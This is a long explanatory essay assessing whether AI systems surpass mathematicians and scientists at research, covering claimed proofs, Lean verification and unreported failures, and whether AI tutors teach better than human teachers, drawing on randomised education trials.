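Theorem proving is a good subject for training and testing AI because a program can check the proofs. But mathematicians do more than prove theorems. Like researchers in any field, they choose a question, find an approach, carry it out, check the result and explain it to others. An AI system may be better than researchers at some of these tasks and worse at others. A company may announce that its model has solved a famous problem without saying much about who chose the problem or whether anyone understands the solution.

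### From school competitions to open problems

In 2021 OpenAI researchers were elated when a model they had trained scored 55% on a test of grade-school mathematics. Children aged nine to 12 scored 60% on the same test, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

By July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), it solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. It worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and former medallists marked its work for OpenAI. On the hardest problem, its output stated that it had no answer. The contest compared the model with gifted secondary-school pupils, on problems that had already been solved and were meant to take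 a few hours.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to research. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes its first three tiers as 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Tier 4 added 50 harder problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them when the tier opened in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. That September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

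OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to look for other evidence. The benchmark also can't show that a model has surpassed mathematicians as a group, because a mathematician wrote each problem and knew the answer. A test of that would need problems that nobody has solved.

It isn't always easy to tell whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

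The first famous success came in May 2026, on a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

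An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that break this limit. According to TensorFeed, the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Will Sawin verified the result, and Sawin showed that the number of pairs can reach n^1.014. For a million points, this is only about 1.2 times n, but under the conjecture the exponent had to approach 1 as n grew.

This is among the best-supported AI results in mathematics, because people have confirmed the proof and used it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on the proof, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others that refutes another well-known conjecture.

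The same announcement, from around the start of August 2026, presented ten new results by an early version of Astra. OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. One concerns how large a group of people must be to guarantee that some three of them all have the same relationship to each other. If there are two possible relationships, knowing each other or being strangers, six people are enough. The new result shows that with k possible relationships, the required size grows faster than any exponential function of k. Another result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain algebraic structures determine the mathematical groups they came from.

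OpenAI said the arguments were the model's own and that finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for an earlier model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Navier–Stokes and what a machine check covers

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, produced by a model it had not released. The problem is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem concerns whether solutions to the equations always remain smooth.

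Thousands of AI agents, programs that each work through a task without step-by-step instructions, worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If 2,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, their combined time was 176,000 hours, or 88 years of full-time work for one researcher.

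The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning without causing an error. Lean also doesn't check the paper that accompanies the formal proof.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two proofs. There is therefore good reason to believe that the problem has a solution, but less reason to trust the 166-page written proof.

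### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy. The exceptions included a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture and a result on the zeta function, which attracted the most attention.

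Bernhard Riemann connected the zeta function to the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero are complex numbers whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims to prove that it is never more than 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that gets thinner higher up the complex plane. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had done this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

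The quality of the rest is uneven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because experts had only had a day to read the collection.

At first, 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, had Lean proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By late November, about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference, although the two figures may also count different things. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results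 to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked.

### Nine per cent of what?

The 372 families came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, or about 9%. The model's actual success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model attempted but not which ones it failed to solve. Sutherland argues that OpenAI should publish those too, because without them nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

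Leaving out the failures also understates how much time the model needed for each success. If the model spent three hours on every problem, whether or not it succeeded, it used about 32 hours for each family it solved (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372). The same estimate isn't possible for the ten results from August because, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time, OpenAI didn't mention how many other problems it had tried.

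Some researchers do report their failures. A team that included the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. We can't use these success rates to rank the systems because the problems were so different, but we do know how many problems each system was tried on.

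Even if all of a model's failures on open problems were reported, the results wouldn't show whether it is better than mathematicians. Open problems are by definition ones that people haven't solved, so mathematicians score zero on any list of them, and a model can outscore them by solving just one.

Suppose mathematicians and a model both try 100 new questions and solve 40 each, but only 20 of those are the same.

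| | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People succeed** | 20 | 20 |
| **People fail** | 20 | 40 |

The model and the people are equally good, since each answered 40 of the 100 questions. The model answered 20 of the 40 questions that people answered and 20 of the 60 that they did not. Which side seems to be ahead therefore depends on which questions the comparison includes.

The First Proof test has the opposite bias from a list of open problems, because the mathematicians who wrote it had already solved every question, so a model could at best match them. They have no ties to AI companies, and each contributed a question from their own unpublished research and kept the answer encrypted online until the test was over, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). A model can't have seen the answers in its training data, and nobody can drop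 the questions it fails. OpenAI attempted all ten questions in February 2026. A fair contest would use questions that neither side had tried and give both the same amount of time.

### The claims since October

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more problems and released two of the proofs so that experts could begin to study them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn round. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain problems.

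The third concerns another Millennium problem, whether the Yang–Mills theory that underlies much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

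On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his personal website that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He posted a four-page explanation and 17 million lines of Lean code. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, there was no version that a person could read, and an early draft was more than 250,000 pages long.

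HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kontorovich thought a proof Lean accepts would very likely satisfy him too, but said he didn't yet understand it. In early December the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a headline that the Lean proof had passed a check in under 48 hours. If it did, the main remaining doubt is whether the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly. The Clay Institute, whose rules require two years of scrutiny, had not decided whether to award a prize.

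| Result (2026) | Evidence available | Still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Proof that experts have read, verified and built on | Little |
| Ten Astra results, August | A Lean proof of each | How many other problems the model tried |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Lean proof and a 166-page paper | Whether the paper's own argument is right |
| 372 families, October | Lean proofs of about 42% of main results | Most of the others |
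| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Published proofs | Experts' verdicts |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | OpenAI's announcement | Everything, until the proof appears |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | 17 million lines of Lean | Experts' verdicts, and how the proof works |

### Who is ahead at each part of mathematical research

People still seem to be ahead at choosing questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, quoted in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), said that he works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". People at OpenAI also decided which problem would be impressive to solve. They turned the company's model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone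 Freaked Out*.

The October release may be an exception. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can sometimes find questions worth answering. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his own field and thought seven were relevant. He might not find many more among 30 new papers by people.

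It is harder to judge whether people or AI systems are better at finding an approach. Bloom reviewed the model's full output on the unit-distance problem and noted that most people who had worked on the problem had tried to prove Erdős's conjecture because, like him, they believed it was true, whereas the model tried to refute it. In a passage quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Bloom attributed the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of existing techniques. This is consistent with how a student can outperform its teachers by combining what they know. But patience can't be the whole explanation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had also tried to disprove the conjecture and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

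A dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how hard it can be to establish where an approach came from. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach the pair had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. The model carried out the proof either way, but if Buckmaster is right, people deserve more of the credit for the idea.

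AI systems most clearly outperform human researchers at carrying out an approach. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the AlphaEvolve results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, in fields where many of them weren't experts. That is an advantage in speed and breadth, not quality. The unit-distance proof and the Lean-checked results support a stronger claim, because mathematicians had tried and failed to solve those problems, in some cases for decades. Judged by who produced a valid proof, the models surpassed the people who had worked on those problems.

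Gowers said that AI systems improved during 2026 from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. This is one person's impression, but he has spent years trying to get computers to prove theorems by a different method, and he admits that one of the main reasons for his group's work has now disappeared.

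People and computers now share the work of checking. A computer can verify 17 million lines of code step by step, which no person could do. People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the right one, and a human team noticed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof.

The models are worse than human researchers at explaining their work. Tao complains that an AI proof may spend pages on something obvious and then compress the hardest part into a few sentences, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, found that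 the manuscripts he read were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI has mainly asked its models for proofs, so their explanations might improve quickly if developers found a good way to reward clarity. That would be difficult because only a reader can tell whether an explanation is clear.

### Solutions without understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter signed by him and 24 other Fields medallists. The signatories accept that AI models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they argue that solving problems was never the main purpose of mathematics.

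The signatories argue that solving a famous problem has until now been good evidence of progress in understanding, because whoever solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the idea until a student could learn it from a textbook. A company that uses open problems to test its models gets the solution without necessarily producing the idea, and may publish it in a rush, without explaining it or citing earlier work. Once the problem is solved, people also have less reason to work on it and find the idea themselves. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

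The signatories also worry about students. Supervisors often choose a problem for what a student will learn by solving it, and a student who can get the solution from a machine may miss that learning.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with this last point and gives an example. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

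| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He found that nth powers always end in a constant, n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The discovery didn't help with Fermat, but he later understood the subject much better than if a teacher had told him.

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he refused to sign because he doesn't accept that understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding because they need it to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he didn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their attitude was wrong.

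Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a different reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He doesn't think it is necessarily a defect if an AI's proof takes many mathematicians working together to interpret.

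A weakness of the comparison is that whoever wrote each part of the classification understood it, while there may be nobody who understands any part of a 250,000-page draft. The unit-distance result better supports Nguyen's view, because mathematicians extracted the argument from a long transcript, rewrote it and soon used it to prove other things. But that was one result, and if hundreds arrive at once, mathematicians may not have time to do the same for each.

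Whether AI has surpassed mathematicians depends partly on the measure. Models are ahead on a growing list of problems if we count theorems proved, but a correct proof that nobody can follow has so far added very little to what people understand.

### Research that needs experiments

Outside mathematics, the evidence that AI systems surpass researchers is much weaker. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

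This resembles the pattern in mathematics, with the agents strongest at carrying out the work. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer too harshly. On the other hand, the agents had the advantage that experiments in AI research run on computers, so an agent can perform them itself without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover.

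Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes may be new to science whether or not the group is right. But if the group had already chosen the question and found much of the answer, the discovery is poor evidence that Claude can do those parts of research. Settling this dispute, like Buckmaster's complaint, would require a full record of what people had given the model.

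AI companies also publish figures about their own research. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. By this definition, people still choose the questions. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

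Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models produced the ratings, and it has a reason to report a high number because it sells Claude. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how Anthropic divides its work, not whether Claude does it better than people. A company may give a quarter of its work to an AI system that is worse than its researchers but much cheaper.

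A direct comparison would be difficult even if everyone were perfectly honest, because checking ideas by experiment is slow and expensive. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 proofs, of which ten are valid. A proof checker can find those ten in an afternoon, and the 990 failures do little harm. If the model instead proposes 1,000 drugs, of which ten work, and each takes a year and a million dollars to test, nobody will test them all, so somebody has to choose about 20. A biologist who can propose only 50 drugs but has a good sense of which ones are promising may well do better than the model. The patience that Bloom saw in the unit-distance proof is much less useful when each attempt is so expensive.

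Experiments can also give the wrong answer. Suppose we did test all 1,000 drugs, in trials that detect a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly approve a useless one 5% of the time. About eight of the ten good drugs would pass, along with about 50 of the 990 bad ones. Counting all 58 or so as successes would make the model look about six times as good as it was, and we would need more trials to discover the error.

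If a trial takes five years, the result will describe a model that its developer stopped using long before. By then, scientists will have used newer models in their own work, so there may be no unaided scientists left to compare the old model with. The comparison is easier in fields with quick and accurate simulations, but there it shows only whether the model or the scientists are better at predicting the simulation's results.

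## Whether AI systems teach people better than human teachers do

Most teaching covers material that thousands of people have already explained in writing. A model trained on all those explanations may well explain fractions better than the average teacher, even though mathematicians complain that AI systems explain new proofs badly. But better explanations alone don't make it a better teacher, because the aim of teaching is for pupils to be able to add fractions without help a week later.

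The measure of good teaching is what pupils can later do without help. Correct explanations contribute to this, and lessons that pupils like may too, but a pupil can enjoy and understand a flawless explanation and remember none of it. Scores that pupils earn while help is available are especially misleading, because they partly measure the helper's ability.

### Better practice and worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) showed how far these measures can diverge. They ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.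 A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

| Practised with | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils relied on GPT Base for answers they should have worked out themselves.

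GPT Tutor mostly prevented this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating that as a gain in learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that pupils who had practised on their own did just as well on the exam, so neither chatbot in this trial taught pupils more than a textbook did.

### Effect size and Bloom's two sigma

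Trials use different tests, so researchers usually convert their results to an effect size:

d = (average of taught group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a new way of teaching raises the average by 5 points and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pupil taught the new way would outscore about 69% of the comparison group.

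| Effect size | An average pupil rises to about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | the 54th percentile |
| 0.2 | the 58th |
| 0.5 | the 69th |
| 1 | the 84th |
| 2 | the 98th |

Effect sizes from different studies are less comparable than they look. An effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation of scores, so a 5-point gain has an effect size of 1 in a selective school where the standard deviation is only 5, and a smaller one where scores vary more. A test of exactly what the lesson covered also tends to show a larger effect than a general exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomised education trials with standardised tests, in which the median effect was only 0.10.

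In 1984 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor outperformed pupils in ordinary classes by two standard deviations, or "two sigma". *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) notes that later studies have confirmed that individual tutoring helps substantially. Few school systems can afford it, and Bloom asked how they could get the same results more cheaply.

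Claims that software can match a human tutor predate ChatGPT. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that some intelligent tutoring systems, programs that track what a pupil knows and adapt their help, taught about as well as human tutors, according to *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). But many adaptive programs depend on a large bank of exercises prepared in advance, whereas a language model can discuss almost any subject.

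### AI compared with no extra help

De Simone and colleagues tested an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pairs on task. Pupils were admitted by lottery, and those not selected had no extra lessons.

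After six weeks, the pupils offered a place in the AI-assisted lessons scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. This is some of the best evidence that such lessons can improve more than how pupils do on material they have just practised.

The study doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to AI. The programme offered 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, and 18 hours with a teacher and a grammar book might have helped as much. Many pupils also missed the final test, which about 64% of the lottery's winners took but only 50% of the losers did. Such uneven dropout can bias a result in either direction.

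De Simone and colleagues estimated that each day of attendance added about 0.031 standard deviations. If pupils kept learning at that rate, two sessions a week for a 36-week school year would add about 2.2 standard deviations (72 × 0.031), slightly more than Bloom's two sigma. The trial lasted only twelve sessions, so it didn't test whether the gains would continue at that rate.

Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and only one group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points, an effect size of 0.21. If AI had no lasting effect, chance would produce a difference at least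 that large about 7% of the time.

The first of these results may be too high, because the AI group broke the test's rules more often. Excluding everyone who admitted to breaking them reduces the effect to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The trial also shows why we shouldn't rely on learners' opinions, since people in the AI group rated their own knowledge no higher than people in the other group rated theirs.

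Ordinary chatbots therefore seem to have harmed the Turkish pupils and helped the American undergraduates. One explanation is that the undergraduates had a reason to learn, because each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. They most commonly used ChatGPT to explain concepts. The 9% of users who mainly used it to write for them submitted better essays on the day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of the group without AI. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because people chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who delegated their writing may have been less interested in the topic.

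### Human tutors who use AI

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied a program that suggests replies to human tutors. They randomly chose which of 783 tutors would have it for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors taught mathematics by text chat to 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time if their tutor had the program and 62% of the time if not.

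The pass rate rose most among pupils of the lower-rated tutors, from 56% to 65%, while pupils of the best tutors gained much less. The program seems to have helped weaker tutors teach more like good ones, which it could do without being better than the good ones.

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on year-end tests, but the trial was unlikely to detect one because pupils often switched between tutors with and without the program. They roughly estimate that a full year with the program would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st. A clear improvement at the end of a lesson may therefore make very little difference by the end of the year.

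*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi, describes a trial in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools used Eedi's mathematics platform for seven weeks. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, some received a written hint and others a text chat with one of 17 expert tutors. In some of these chats, chosen at random, Google's LearnLM model drafted each message for the tutor to approve, edit or replace.

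The best measure of learning was whether the pupil answered the first question on the next topic correctly. Pupils did so 66.2% of the time after a chat that LearnLM drafted, 60.7% after a chat with a tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point difference between the two kinds of chat has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so tutors probably did better with LearnLM but may have done slightly worse. Some tutors said they had learned new techniques from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in chats without it, the trial would have understated its benefit.

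The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with a tiny change, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. But an expert checked every message before a pupil saw it, so the trial can't show how well LearnLM would teach alone.

Pupils may also learn more from AI tutoring when they have human tutors as well. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026), pupils with access to both human tutors and AI tutoring made more progress on standardised tests than pupils with AI tutoring alone. The researchers apparently didn't assign pupils to the two groups at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the trials.

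Teachers can rely on AI too much, just as pupils can. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a draft study described by FutureEd, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools in 2025. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the GPT Base trial, suspects that the teachers used AI to produce homework and lesson plans and put little of their own thought into them.

### AI in place of a teacher

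To find out whether AI teaches better than people, researchers have to compare it with a person teaching without it. Some studies make a similar comparison but test only part of a teacher's work. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. They found no significant difference in learning between the two kinds of hint. But the human tutors wrote their hints in advance, so they lacked the advantage of seeing what each person was doing wrong.

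Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students attempt problems together before the lecturer explains anything, in an introductory physics course at Harvard. It was a crossover trial. Each student tried both kinds of lesson, so differences in ability between groups mattered less. KQED reports that the AI tutor used the same activities and the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for the class, and encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

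Miller and Kestin say that people learned faster from the AI tutor, with gains "approaching a standard deviation". An effect of that size would lift an average learner to nearly the 84th percentile. This is probably the strongest result in favour of AI, since the tutor was compared with carefully designed classes at a leading university. But the trial measured only immediate gains, and it compared a private lesson with a shared one. Kestin also wrote the notes that both lessons were based on, so the result may mainly show that his teaching works better one to one.

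Northcutt and colleagues left more of the work to AI tutors, which planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems themselves, and compared them with expert human tutors. In summer 2026 they recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 23, and tested them on questions like those in the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Each person then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards everyone took a new test without help.

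People improved 6.2 percentage points more with AI than with the videos, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They improved 0.6 points less with AI than with the human tutors, with a 90% interval for the difference of −2.2 to +1.0. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call AI and the human tutors equivalent if the entire interval fell within 4.1 points of zero. It did for the whole test and the mathematics section, but not for the verbal section.

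They also report that the best AI tutor had a higher average than the human tutors in five of seven subject areas. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because each AI tutor taught only about 80 people in each section. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so even if all 13 tutors were equally good, luck alone would make the best one look about three points better than it was. Luck would matter even more in a single subject area, which has fewer questions.

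Northcutt and colleagues also had little data on human tutors. They analysed transcripts of 1,971 AI sessions but only 135 human ones. Their main statistical test had 1.59 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind its margin of error). Such a low number suggests that very few tutors gave most of the human lessons. Handshake AI both conducted and funded the study.

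Surgical training is partly manual, but trials in this field have compared AI directly with expert instructors. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with medical students. One found no significant difference, and another favoured AI. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four studies and finds a small advantage for AI, with low certainty. In one trial, described in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students taught by AI said they would prefer to have both AI and expert instruction.

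### What a tutor does besides explaining

A tutor also has to work out why a pupil is wrong. A pupil who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the tops and the bottoms separately, and another worked example may not help unless someone points this out. The trials hardly tested this ability. Eedi's platform gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer, and in the GRE trial both human and AI tutors received a list of the learner's mistakes. Expert tutors judged how well the AI lesson plans addressed those mistakes, but some models they ranked low still produced learning gains as large as the human tutors did.

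The trials provide more evidence about when to hold back an answer. Pupils with GPT Tutor did better on the exam than those with GPT Base, although the teachers' input may have contributed as well as the hints. Tutor CoPilot made tutors about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. But LearnLM often held back for too long. Tutors most often edited its drafts to adjust the pace before the pupil lost patience, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept generating questions about why it was right.

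AI may make people less willing to keep trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI help, but gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work without it. Most tutoring trials aren't designed to detect this because their participants have outside reasons to continue. The Middlebury undergraduates and the GRE learners were paid, and Eedi's pupils were in school. Northcutt and colleagues also excluded unfinished sessions and sessions with signs of low effort. If some people who gave up with an AI tutor would have kept going with a human one, excluding them hides an advantage of human tutors.

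Keeping people practising may matter more than explaining things well. In the mathematics part of the GRE trial, people sent more messages to AI tutors that replied faster, people who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and people who solved more problems improved more. These are correlations, but much of the benefit may have come from practice. The trial had no group that practised without a tutor, so it couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of the tutors' explanations.

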